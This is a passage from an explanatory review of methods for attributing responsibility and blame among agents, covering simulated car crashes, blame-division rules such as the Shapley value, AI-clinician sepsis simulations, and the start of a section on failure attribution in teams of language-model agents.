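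*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses a similar score without the normalisation, which keeps the size of the effect visible. It illustrates the score with two autonomous vehicles approaching a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. The first vehicle has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop when it brakes, and the second has a 0.6 chance. If both brake, the crash probability is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

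If neither brakes, the first vehicle receives 0.64 and the second 0.24. These add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the vehicles could have avoided, and nobody is responsible for the other 0.12. The DoR values for the same crash would be about 0.73 and 0.27, which don't show the unavoidable part.

The junction example also shows how capability affects such scores. Both vehicles did the same thing, but the first scores higher because it had the better chance of stopping. If its owner had neglected the tyres, so that it too failed to stop 60 per cent of the time, its DoR would have fallen from 0.73 to 0.5, equal to the second vehicle's. Poor maintenance would have lowered the score because the calculation treats each vehicle's abilities as given. An investigator who thought of the tyres could add the owner's choice to the model as an earlier action.

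### The last chance to avoid a crash

The rule that everyone acts safely after the chosen stage strongly affects how crashes that develop over several stages are explained. An early risky action counts only to the extent that perfect driving by everyone afterwards could not undo its effects.

Suppose one car approaches a red light without slowing down while another approaches the same junction on green. At the first stage, either car could stop, but neither does. By the second stage, the first car is going too fast to stop before the junction. The second car still has time to brake, but its driver does not, and the cars collide.

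At the first stage, the crash probability is zero even if both drivers repeat what they did, because the calculation assumes safe driving from then on, which means the car on green would brake at the second stage. That leaves nothing to explain at the first stage, so neither driver receives a share for it. At the second stage, only the car on green could have prevented the crash, so its DoR is 1 and the DoR of the car that ran the light is 0.

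Adding some uncertainty hardly changes this result. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance after the first stage that the road would be too slippery for the car on green to stop, and either driver could have removed this risk by braking immediately. Each car then receives 0.05 for the first stage. At the second stage, the car on green could still have lowered the crash probability from 1 to 0.1, so it receives another 0.9. The final scores are 0.95 for the car on green and 0.05 for the car that ran the red light.

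This result is reasonable for some purposes. An engineer designing collision avoidance for the second car would want to know that the car missed a clear opportunity to brake, whoever had the right of way. But the same number would be a poor reason to fine the second driver, who was entitled to expect the other car to stop.

Niu and colleagues need an assumption about later behaviour, because the record of one crash doesn't show how people would have behaved in a different one. Assuming safe driving is simple and treats everyone alike, but it gives the benefit of the doubt to whoever creates a danger early on, and it means assuming that even a drunk driver would have driven safely from the next stage onwards.

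A driver who followed the safe policy would need to know more than real drivers do. The policy selects each action using the positions of all the vehicles, including any hidden behind a parked van. The members of a coalition also choose the best combination of actions together, but two strangers approaching a junction can't agree in advance that one will swerve and the other will brake. A positive score therefore shows that a well-informed and well-coordinated driver could have reduced the risk. It doesn't show whether the actual driver could have known what to do, a question that is central to Thompson's account of moral responsibility. Niu and colleagues note that investigators often don't know what the agents knew, and they see this as a reason to use a method that doesn't depend on that knowledge.

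### Three simulated collisions

Niu and colleagues tested the DoR on three collisions in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. They describe the collisions as instances of safety violations from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The publication they cite, *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007), catalogues types of crashes rather than individual cases. It sorts about 5.9 million police-reported crashes from a 2004 database into 37 scenarios to help researchers decide which safety problems to work on first.

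The entry for running a red light is typical. In daylight and clear weather, on an urban road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour, a vehicle going straight enters a junction against the light and hits another vehicle crossing from the side. Najm and colleagues put the number of such crashes at about 254,000 and report that inattention is unusually common among them. The entry has statistics on injuries and costs, but it doesn't describe particular drivers or record what the police or a court decided about them.

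For the calculation, Niu and colleagues represented the road as a grid of cells and assumed that moves always succeed, so a vehicle that chooses to enter a neighbouring cell gets there. The results were:

| Collision | Scores | Meaning under the definition |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 0 | Only one agent could have changed the outcome |
| Second | 0.5, 0 and 0.5 | Two agents mattered equally and the third could not have helped |
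| Third | 1 and 0 | Only one agent could have changed the outcome |

These tests are easier than they look because they assume that moves always succeed. Without chance, a crash at any stage is either still avoidable or already certain. It changes from avoidable to certain only once on the recorded path, and the agents' actions at every other stage make no difference to the result. The whole score therefore depends on the last stage at which the agents could still have avoided the crash.

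The scores are round numbers because, at the decisive stage, each coalition either prevents the crash or fails to. With two agents, the only possible results are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each. A score such as 0.73 would need either more agents or some uncertainty about what their actions would achieve.

Niu and colleagues write that the two agents responsible for the second collision had to "cooperate" to prevent it, but also that either could have prevented it alone. Only one of these claims can be right, and the scores don't show which, because they are the same in both cases, as in the first two rows of the two-car table. The third agent's score of zero means that it had no useful action left at the decisive stage, but it may have helped to create the danger before then.

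Cell size could also matter. A finer grid has more stages, which could shift the last moment when the crash was avoidable to a point where different vehicles could still stop. In the red-light example, treating the two stages as one would give the drivers 0.5 each, since either could have prevented the crash at the start of the combined stage.

Calculating the scores took between 1.55 and 88.49 seconds. That is fast enough for an investigation after the event, and recovering data from the vehicles would take far longer. But these collisions involved only two or three agents.

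### Larger groups

The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of agents. Each extra agent doubles the number of coalitions, as each extra feature does in SHAP, and the program must find the safest actions for each coalition at every stage. The number of states also grows. Four vehicles on a road with eight cells have 4,096 possible combinations of positions, and ten vehicles have more than a billion. Niu and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the computation.

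To find agents that might be responsible, the first method tests one agent's change at a time and leaves out those whose change makes no difference. It then calculates the DoR for the rest. This works well when a vehicle could have prevented the crash on its own, and it removes most of the uninvolved traffic with little computation.

However, testing one change at a time can fail when several agents had to act together. In the second row of the two-car table, changing only A's action or only B's leaves the crash probability at 1. The test would therefore clear both cars, although each has a DoR of 0.5. Such cases are common in problems of many hands, where one person acting better would often have made no difference unless someone else had too.

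The second shortcut uses distance. Niu and colleagues show that the DoR takes less computation and memory if the model has an exponential decay property, meaning that one agent's influence on another shrinks exponentially with the distance between them in the network of interactions. The program can then concentrate on nearby agents. This assumption suits ordinary city traffic, where a car three streets away rarely affects a collision, but it is less plausible on a crowded motorway, where one driver's sudden braking can affect vehicles a long way behind.

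### How agents differ from features

Other researchers have also moved from features to agents. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, distinguish explanations of which parts of an agent's observations affected its decision from explanations of which agents mattered to the team's result. Weinberg argues that SHAP and LIME struggle with actions that unfold over time and with interactions between agents. The main differences are:

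| | Feature attribution | Contribution explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Inputs to one model, such as income and debt | Agents whose actions affected the outcome, such as vehicles |
| Quantity divided | The gap between the model's output for one case and its average output | The change in an outcome or its probability if agents had acted differently |
| Baseline | Feature values from a reference population | Alternative conduct, such as safe or random actions |
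| Question answered | Which inputs moved this output? | Which agents' actions made a difference to this outcome? |
| Data needed | The model and a set of reference records | A record of all the agents' actions, the alternatives open to them and a model of what would have followed |
| Likely user | An applicant, model developer or auditor | An accident investigator, engineer, insurer or regulator |

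Contribution explanations and feature attributions can be used together. If a contribution explanation identifies an autonomous car that failed to brake, an engineer can use a feature attribution to look for the camera or radar input that led to the failure. A contribution score covers the car as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the fault lay in a sensor, the software or the safety driver.

The data for contribution explanations are harder to get than the data for feature attributions. A bank can run its own credit model as often as it likes, but a crash investigator needs records from several vehicles, which may belong to rival companies. A feature attribution also describes an existing model that someone can query. The investigator must build a model of what would have happened otherwise, and an error in it affects every agent's score.

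Choosing a baseline is as much of a problem here as it is in credit scoring. An investigator chooses which conduct to compare an agent's actions with, just as a lender chooses which people to compare an applicant with. The DoR uses the safest available actions as its baseline. Chen and colleagues replace an agent's actions with random ones and measure how much the team's reward changes. Weinberg also used random actions in his experiments.

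A driver might brake as hard as possible and still hit a van that has swerved across the road. Compared with safe conduct, the driver's score is 0 because no better action was available. Compared with random conduct, the same driver might earn credit for making the crash less likely. Random actions are a reasonable baseline for measuring what a trained agent adds to its team, but a court would be unlikely to excuse a driver just for doing better than random.

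Random baselines also produce both positive and negative scores, and converting them to percentages can hide the sign. In one of Weinberg's simulations, two predators chased a prey. Replacing the first with a random agent improved the team's result from 0 to 8.33, so the first predator's actions were harming the team. The second scored +3.33, so its actions helped. Weinberg lists their normalised contributions as 71.4 and 28.6 per cent, which does not show that the first predator's contribution was harmful.

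Unlike the DoR, Weinberg's tool replaces an agent's actions over the whole episode and uses a learned causal model to simulate how the others would have responded. In the red-light crash, this could give an early mistake more weight, because the calculation doesn't assume that everyone drives perfectly afterwards. But the result depends on how well the learned model predicts behaviour. Weinberg acknowledges this and notes that the models in his experiments may have been too simple for some environments.

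### Claims about accountability

Niu and colleagues write in their abstract that their results indicate the DoR "enhances explainability of decision-making" and the assignment of accountability. Their experiments don't test either claim. The researchers didn't ask investigators, drivers or anyone else to use the scores, so they have no evidence that the scores helped people understand a crash better or make better decisions about it. They also didn't compare the scores with findings of fault by police officers, insurers or courts. The crash catalogue couldn't have supplied such findings, since its entries describe types of crash.

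The experiments do show that the procedure works on small simulated crashes and produces scores that follow from its definition, which is a necessary first step. Researchers could next take crashes that professional investigators had already examined, calculate the scores without looking at the investigators' conclusions, and see where the two differed. Agreement wouldn't prove the score right, because investigators apply traffic law and the DoR doesn't account for it. But the disagreements would show how often a case like the red-light crash arises in practice.

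Studies with people provide slightly more evidence for other contribution explanations, though not about accountability. Chen and colleagues showed 36 participants replays of simulated games in which different methods had marked the most important agents, and asked which explanation best matched the participants' intuition and helped them understand the team's strategy. The researchers had developed one of the methods themselves; 75 per cent of participants said its explanations were closer to human intuition, and 58 per cent found it helpful for identifying flaws in the strategy.

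They also tested whether the explanations were useful to engineers. Disturbing the observations of the agent their method ranked highest reduced the team's reward more than attacks guided by three other methods, and correcting that agent's actions also improved the reward more. These results are good reasons to use such a method to debug a team of software agents. But none of the participants had to decide who should pay for a loss or whether an agent had broken a rule. An explanation that matches people's intuitions could also confirm a mistaken first impression. Weinberg also says his tool supports accountability and regulatory compliance, but his 90 simulated episodes involved no human participants.

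Niu and colleagues are more cautious about what the DoR covers than about what it achieves. They acknowledge that it omits social norms and the letter of the law, and these omissions cause the strange result in the red-light example. The model includes positions and actions but no traffic signals with legal force, so it cannot represent one driver's right to rely on another to stop. Adding the law would require more than another term in the formula, because someone would have to decide whether, and from what point, a driver with right of way must still guard against other people's violations.

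They also list chain collisions as a limit. Because the model treats the first crash as permanent, every later stage has a crash probability of 1 whatever anyone does. If two cars collide and a lorry following too closely hits the wreck a few seconds later, the lorry driver's failure to stop adds nothing to the score, even if the second impact caused all the injuries.

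## Other ways to divide responsibility among agents

Niu and colleagues chose both what to divide among the agents and which rule to divide it by, but an investigator could make these choices separately. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares five rules for dividing the same quantity. The rules often disagree, and each has at least one drawback for holding agents to account.

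### Measuring the loss

Triantafyllou and colleagues also use a multi-agent Markov decision process, but they assess how a team behaves in general instead of one recorded event. Each agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The team's performance *J* is the reward that its policies earn on average, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The loss, which they call inefficiency, is the gap between the best possible performance and the actual one:

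$$\Delta=J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)$$

Here π is the agents' actual joint policy and π* is the best one available. The rules also use the improvement that a smaller group *S* could have made without help:

$$\Delta_S=J(\pi^*_S,\pi_{-S})-J(\pi)$$

The improvement for a group of agents *S* is how much better the team would have done if the members of *S* had switched to their best policies while everyone else kept the same policies. A rule turns these improvements into a non-negative blame score for each agent.

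In the red-light crash from the previous section, Niu and colleagues' assumption of safe driving afterwards gave the car on green a score of 1. Here the other driver instead "carried on as before", driving as badly as in reality throughout. Either car could then have prevented the whole loss alone, one by stopping at the light and the other by braking, so the Shapley value gives each 0.5.

Triantafyllou and colleagues list properties that a rule might have. Three of them match Shapley's axioms: efficiency (here, scores that add up to exactly the loss), symmetry, and zero blame for an agent that makes no difference. The others that matter most for accountability are:

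- **Validity:** the scores never add up to more than the loss.
- **Rationality:** no agent or group receives more blame than the improvement it could have made on its own.
- **Performance monotonicity:** an agent's score does not rise when it adopts a policy under which the team does at least as well, if the others keep their policies.
- **Blackstone consistency:** an agent does not receive extra blame because the investigator is unsure how the agents behave. The name refers to the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

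### Five rules

Marginal contribution is the simplest rule. It assigns each agent responsibility equal to the improvement it could have made alone, which is Δ for a group containing only that agent.

Max-efficient rationality assigns as much total blame as the rationality property allows. If several divisions of blame reach that total, the investigator needs a way to choose between them.

The Shapley value is calculated as before, with Δ*_S* as the worth of each coalition. Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, averages what an agent adds to coalitions of the others. It gives equal weight to each possible coalition, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to each order in which the agents could join. The two rules give the same answer when there are only two agents.

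Triantafyllou and colleagues' own rule, average participation, goes through every group that the agents could form. It splits the improvement that each group could have made equally among the members who are pivotal, meaning that they would add something to at least one group. It then averages over all the groups. For a pivotal agent *i*,

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^n-1}\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\Delta_S}{p(S)}$$

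where *n* is the number of agents and *p(S)* is the number of pivotal agents in *S*.

Small examples show how far apart the rules can be. In each of these the loss is 1, and nobody acted to prevent it.

| Case | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, and either could have prevented the loss | 1 each, total 2 | Total 1, split undetermined | 0.5 each, total 1 | 0.5 each, total 1 | 0.5 each, total 1 |
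| Two agents, and both had to act | 0 each | 0 each | 0.5 each, total 1 | 0.5 each, total 1 | 0.17 each, total 0.33 |
| Three agents, any two of whom could have prevented the loss | 0 each | 0 each | 0.33 each, total 1 | 0.5 each, total 1.5 | 0.19 each, total 0.57 |

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, can avoid a loss if at least two of them act. A adds nothing by acting alone. A adds 1 if only B or only C has already agreed to act, and nothing if both have, because the loss is already avoided. A's Banzhaf index is the average of these four contributions, 0.5. Under the Shapley value, A adds 1 only when it joins second, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so A gets a third.

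Marginal contribution scores need not add up to the loss, so they can distinguish the first two cases, which the Shapley value can't. A score of 1 for each agent is accurate as an explanation, since each could have prevented the entire loss, but charging the agents according to those scores would collect twice the damage.

When both agents had to act, marginal contribution assigns no blame to either. Max-efficient rationality has the same result, for a reason that sounds fair. It excuses any agent that could not have helped on its own, so when this is true of every agent, none is blamed. Thompson rejected a similar excuse from officials.

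Mu and Najib's snowy junction example shows a milder version of the problem. The first vehicle alone could have cut the crash probability by 0.8, and the second alone by 0.4. Marginal contribution would therefore assign a total responsibility of 1.2, although the two vehicles together could have cut the probability by only 0.88.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove which properties each rule has in general:

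| Property | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficiency | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker version |
| Rationality | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Symmetry | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance monotonicity | Yes | No | No | No | Weaker version |

### When better conduct raises the score

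The Shapley value does not satisfy performance monotonicity, so an agent can improve its conduct and receive more blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues give payoffs that produce this result. The payoffs could describe two firms, A and B, that share a leaking pipe. Each can do nothing, apply a quick patch or carry out a proper repair. A proper repair by either firm is worth 2 to them jointly. A patch is worth only 0.9, and it seals the pipe so that the other firm can no longer repair it.

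| | B does nothing | B patches | B repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A does nothing** | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| **A patches** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **A repairs** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

At first both firms do nothing. The loss is 2 and either could have prevented it, so the Shapley value gives each firm 1.

Now suppose that A applies a patch while B still does nothing. The joint result improves from 0 to 0.9, and the loss falls to 1.1. A's patch rules out a repair, so B can no longer do anything useful. Because only A could have done better, the Shapley value assigns the whole 1.1 to A and nothing to B. A's score therefore rises from 1 to 1.1, even though its patch made things better for both firms.

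Changing the weights wouldn't help. In the first situation, symmetry and efficiency alone fix the scores at 1 each. In the second, any rule that gives zero to an agent who makes no difference must give B zero, and efficiency then leaves 1.1 for A. Therefore, as Triantafyllou and colleagues state, no rule can satisfy symmetry, efficiency, zero blame for irrelevant agents and performance monotonicity together.

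Whether A's higher score is a fault depends on how the score is used. It correctly shows that all of the loss remaining after the patch depended on A, which an engineer might want to know. But if a regulator fines each firm in proportion to its score, A would have saved money by leaving the pipe alone. With normalisation, as in Niu and colleagues' score, A's share would rise from 0.5 to 1.

Marginal contribution avoids this, since A's score falls from 2 to 1.1. Average participation also lowers A's score here, from 1 to about 0.73, but it guarantees performance monotonicity only while the same agents remain pivotal, and B stops being pivotal in this story.

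### Tests on simulated teams

Triantafyllou and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simulation. Two agents steered one figure across a grid of 64 cells, some of which carried heavy penalties. The first agent chose the moves. The second could override a move for a small penalty, and the researchers trained it on a model of how the first agent behaved. They varied the model's accuracy to control how well the second agent performed.

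The second agent performs best when its model of its partner is correct. It also received the least blame in that case under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index. Under those last two methods, the second agent could have lowered its blame by misjudging its partner.

A second simulation varied how many agents had to cooperate. Four agents repeatedly chose between an upper and a lower path and earned a reward if enough of them took the lower one. All four always took the upper path, so they always failed. The researchers gave the agents different weights (1, 2, 3 and 4) and set thresholds so that at least one, two, three or all four agents had to switch.

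Those weights and thresholds determine the total blame under each rule. The table gives the totals as multiples of the loss, and they fit the pattern the researchers report.

| Smallest number of agents who had to switch | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
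| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

Marginal contribution drops from assigning four times the loss to assigning none of it as soon as the task requires two agents. Average participation declines more gradually, but by the last row it leaves 93 per cent of the loss unassigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues accept this in exchange for its other properties, and describe it as a loss of explanatory power. A rule that always assigns everyone zero would satisfy every property on their list except efficiency, but an investigator would learn nothing from it.

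These small simulations were designed to show properties that the researchers had already proved. They confirm that the problems arise in ordinary-looking tasks as well as in specially constructed payoff tables, but they don't show how often the problems would arise among real vehicles or firms.

### Uncertainty about how the agents behave

All these calculations use the agents' policies, which an investigator usually has to estimate from records. Triantafyllou and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with the Shapley value.

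The obvious method, calculating the scores from the best single estimate of each policy, typically gave an agent too much blame in the paper's simulations, and the error grew with the uncertainty.

A more cautious investigator could consider every joint policy that fits the records and use the one under which the team performs best. The total blame then never exceeds the true loss, although one agent can still receive more blame than it should while another receives less.

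For Blackstone consistency, the investigator considers each agent separately and assigns the lowest score that agent would receive under any plausible set of policies. No agent receives more than its full-information score, but the total blame assigned shrinks as the records get worse. With small amounts of uncertainty, the scores from marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality had already fallen to zero. Average participation scores stayed closest to their full-information values, while the Shapley value still assigned more blame in total. In the four-agent task, calculating the Shapley value this way took about 92 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the single estimate.

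The researchers warn that blaming agents too little is also a problem because it weakens the incentive to behave well. The method could also create a worse incentive, which is to keep poor logs. An agent's score is the minimum over all the policies that the records leave plausible, so an operator that keeps poor logs widens that range and can only lower the score. A forum that adopts this rule would need to set record-keeping duties separately, or it would reward the operators who kept the least evidence.

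### Following one action to its outcome

The five rules divide blame for whole policies, but a forum often has to consider a single act, such as one recommendation by a medical AI. A single act is difficult to assess because it changes what other agents do next.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as its example. An AI recommends a treatment at each step, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. Suppose the patient dies, and a simulation shows the patient would probably have lived if the AI had made a different recommendation. That recommendation could have been a worse treatment that the clinician would have overridden. The patient would then have lived because of the clinician's reaction, so the simulation doesn't show that the AI chose the wrong treatment.

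To measure that part of the effect, the researchers compare three versions of events:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone reacts to it naturally.
2. Everything happens as it really did.
3. The AI's real recommendation stands and its later actions stay the same, but the clinician acts as they would have acted in version 1.

The difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2 is the clinician-specific effect, the part of the alternative's benefit that would have come through the clinician's behaviour. The same method works for any agent or group of agents.

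They tested this in a sepsis simulator with eight possible treatments. The aim was to keep the patient alive for 20 rounds or discharge them sooner. They trained the AI on slightly wrong information about how well the drugs worked, which gave the clinician a reason to override it. They also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. From simulated patients who died, they collected 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of survival by at least 0.8.

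Other agents' reactions often accounted for most of the benefit. At a trust level of 0.6, almost 40 per cent of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, so blaming the AI for the whole difference in these cases would have been a mistake. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted all of the AI's actions. An older method, which follows selected paths through a causal diagram, still attributed a positive effect to a clinician who never overrode the AI.

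### Dividing the effect of an action

An action can have effects through other agents and also directly, as when a drug changes a patient's condition. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the total effect between these two routes.

Let $Y_0$ be the actual outcome and $Y_1$ the outcome if the action had been different and everything had followed naturally. Let $Y_3$ be the outcome if the original action stood but all the agents later acted as they would have after the alternative. Then

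$$Y_1-Y_0=(Y_3-Y_0)+(Y_1-Y_3)$$

The first bracket is the part that passes through the agents' later behaviour, and the second is the part that passes through the environment. The two parts sum to the total by simple algebra. The researchers show by example that the parts need not add up under a more natural-looking method, which isolates the environment's part by changing the action and holding every agent's later behaviour at what it actually was.

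In one simulated case, a clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this, 0.374 came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 came from the change in the patient's state.

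The researchers then use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part between the clinician and the AI. They divide the environment's part among the patient's later states, giving more to a state if knowing it would make the estimated effect more certain. Nearly all of that part went to the patient's state at step 13, so a doctor reviewing the case would know to look at that moment.

They also suggest a use in assigning blame. A clinician should foresee how a drug will affect the patient, but may have no way to foresee how the AI will respond, especially if its software is new to them. Leaving out the AI's share of the effect would put 73.5 per cent of the blame for the decision on the clinician. Unlike Niu and colleagues' score, this connects the number to what the agent could have known, but only through a human judgement that clinicians need not predict the AI. If the hospital had trained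 its staff on how the AI responds to overrides, the same calculation would support a figure of 100 per cent.

The AI's remaining 26.5 per cent measures how much its later recommendations would have helped the patient if the clinician had overridden it. Those recommendations were never made, so the figure is not the AI's share of the blame. The AI's actual recommendation at step 10 was also poor, and assessing it would take a separate calculation.

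A gridworld experiment shows a different limitation. Two software agents collected objects and delivered them to matching locations, following instructions from a planner built on a language model. The researchers forced one agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending that agent to a different location. The calculation still assigned the agents' entire share of responsibility to the one that carried the object. It assigned none to the planner because the planner's instructions affected the outcome only through the carrier's movements, which were already credited to the carrier.

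That reasonably describes where the effect entered the environment, but it would be a poor basis for accountability in an organisation, because managers typically affect the world through other people's actions. Thompson's oil executive, who never touched the rig, could receive zero responsibility by the same reasoning.

The larger sepsis experiment used 600 failed treatments and 8,728 alternative actions. The sum of the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects differed from the agents' combined effect by up to 95 per cent. The Shapley value removes this discrepancy because its shares always add up to the combined effect. The clinician's share again fell to zero as the clinician's trust in the AI became complete. A forum should not take that zero to mean the clinician is blameless, since a clinician who accepts every recommendation may have failed to supervise the AI.

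### What the data cannot settle

These methods depend on what would have happened to a particular patient on a particular occasion, which even unlimited data may not reveal. Suppose that half of all patients survive on drug A and half survive on drug B, and that one patient died after taking A. The survival rates would be the same whether the same patients survive on either drug, in which case B would not have helped, or B saves exactly the patients whom A fails, in which case B would have saved this one.

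Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between such possibilities by making two assumptions. They represent chance as a hidden number behind each event and assume that these numbers are independent, which rules out unrecorded factors that influence several events at once. They also assume noise monotonicity, which means that the possible results of an event have a fixed order and that a higher hidden number never leads to a lower result, whatever came before. In the drug example, a patient whose number was too low to survive on A would also have died on B.

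A model with this property can reproduce any pattern of observed data, so the data can never contradict the assumption. The assumption restricts only the answers about what would have happened otherwise, which are the answers a forum wants.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how modelling errors affect estimates of agent-specific effects, using a simulated team of six agents whose true causal model they knew. Small errors in the estimated policies made little difference. Assuming the wrong order for the agents' actions could significantly distort the estimates, although exactly reversing the true order distorted them relatively little. They didn't know the true order in the sepsis simulator, so they repeated the analysis with five other random orders and found similar trends.

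Those trends are averages over thousands of actions. They support general conclusions, such as that clinicians who trust the AI more have less separate influence on the outcome. They don't show that the score for any one patient is reliable, and a forum usually considers one patient's case. The researchers suggest that investigators who can't defend the assumption could report a range instead of a single number, though the shares might then not add up to the whole effect. A wide range would be less convenient for a court but would reflect the evidence more accurately.

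### Counting the changes that would have mattered

An older approach measures responsibility without dividing anything. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a structural model, which represents events as variables and causes as equations connecting them. They ask how many other things would have to change before an agent's action became decisive. If the smallest such number is *k*, the agent's degree of responsibility is

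$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Voting is their standard example. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five others would have to change sides before one voter's choice mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

In the two-agent example, each agent scores 1 if either could have prevented the loss and 0.5 if both had to act. When any two of three agents could have prevented it, each scores 0.5. This rule distinguishes cases that the Shapley value cannot, and unlike marginal contribution, it does not drop to zero when agents have to cooperate. The scores don't add up to the loss, so they can't be used directly to divide a bill. They also ignore probability, so two drivers who could each have prevented a crash would both score 1, no matter how difficult it would have been for one of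 them.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility an agent would expect to bear given what it believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle is loaded and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the loaded rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none. But each thought they had a one in ten chance of firing the fatal shot, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame in this sense depends partly on knowledge, as Thompson thought it should, although someone still has to establish what the agent believed.

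Mu and Najib start from a different test of causation, taken from tort law. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it belongs to a group whose conduct was enough to guarantee that outcome, but would not have been enough without the agent's part. The result is yes or no, and they use the Shapley value to turn it into a degree of responsibility. They also propose software agents that subtract a multiple of this degree from their own reward when choosing actions. The pipe problem matters here because such an agent would have a reason to avoid improvements that raise its degree of responsibility.

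They also claim that an agent's degree of responsibility can't fall when the outcome is widened to include more possibilities, but a simple case contradicts this. Suppose a robot crushes a parcel while packing it, and a driver then delivers it to the wrong house. If the outcome is "the parcel was damaged", the robot's score is 1 and the driver's is 0. If the outcome is "the parcel was damaged or misdelivered", either failure was enough to cause it, and each agent gets 0.5. The robot's score halves although its conduct is the same, so whoever words the complaint can change the scores.

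### What a forum must decide first

The choice of rule depends on what the forum will do with the result. A forum dividing a repair bill needs shares that add up to the total, and among the five rules only the Shapley value always provides them. A regulator setting penalties to improve future conduct has more reason to use marginal contribution, which never penalizes an improvement, even though the penalties may total more or less than the damage. An investigator who wants to know which agents could have prevented an accident might do best with the plain list of improvements that each agent and group could have made, since every rule condenses that list and loses some information.

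The forum must also decide which outcome counts as the loss, which agents to include in the calculation, and what alternative conduct to compare theirs with. It must then decide whether the other agents would have reacted to that alternative conduct or acted as they did, and who gets the benefit of the doubt when the records are unclear. Software can calculate the consequences of these decisions, but it can make them only if someone has built in the answers.

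Another question is whether breaking a rule should matter in itself. Triantafyllou and colleagues give a case that resembles the red-light crash. One driver ignored a stop sign, but they stipulate that no other action by that driver would have avoided the collision. The other driver would probably have avoided it by speeding. A rule based only on consequences puts more blame on the driver who obeyed the law. The researchers accept that an approach based on duties would reverse this, and they intend their methods to complement it.

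One way to combine the two is to first decide which agents broke a duty, then divide the loss among only those agents. This also changes the size of their shares. In the three-agent example, suppose C had no duty to act and the forum treats C's inaction as fixed. Preventing the loss then required both A and B to act, so their Shapley shares rise from a third each to a half each.

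## Finding the responsible agent in systems of language-model agents

Researchers tested the contribution scores in the last two sections mainly on simulated crashes, patients and grid worlds. Teams of language-model agents often fail at real tasks, and each failure leaves a written record. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching the web or running code. When a team of agents returns a wrong answer, its developers want to know which agent to repair. Researchers call the search for that agent failure attribution. Most methods identify one agent and one step instead of dividing responsibility for the failure among the agents.

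### A team and its log

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, use the example of a small team that analyses data. A Planner proposes the steps, a Database agent writes queries and an Analyst interprets the results. Suppose a manager asks this team how much the average order grew between 2024 and 2025, and the team leaves this log:

| Step | Agent | Output |
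|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | A request for the average order in each year |
| 2 | Database | 50 for 2024 and 56 for 2025, from a query that covered only the first half of 2025 |
| 3 | Analyst | Growth of 12 per cent |
| 4 | Planner | Final answer of 12 per cent |

The average for the whole of 2025 was 53, so the right answer was 6 per cent. The Analyst failed to check that all figures covered complete years, as its standing instructions require. A reader of the log can't see those instructions, because the log records only what each agent produced.

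Real logs can be much longer. Many studies use logs from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an Orchestrator directs specialists such as a web-browsing agent. Some of these logs run to 130 steps. Logs also commonly come from CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team for each task. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that a small error, such as an invented fact or a misrouted message, can spread through later rounds until its origin is hard to find.

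### What counts as the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the definition that many later researchers adopted. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Let *Z* be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, let τ be the recorded run, and let τ^(*i*,*t*) be the run after someone corrects agent *i*'s mistake at step *t*. The responsible agent and decisive step are then

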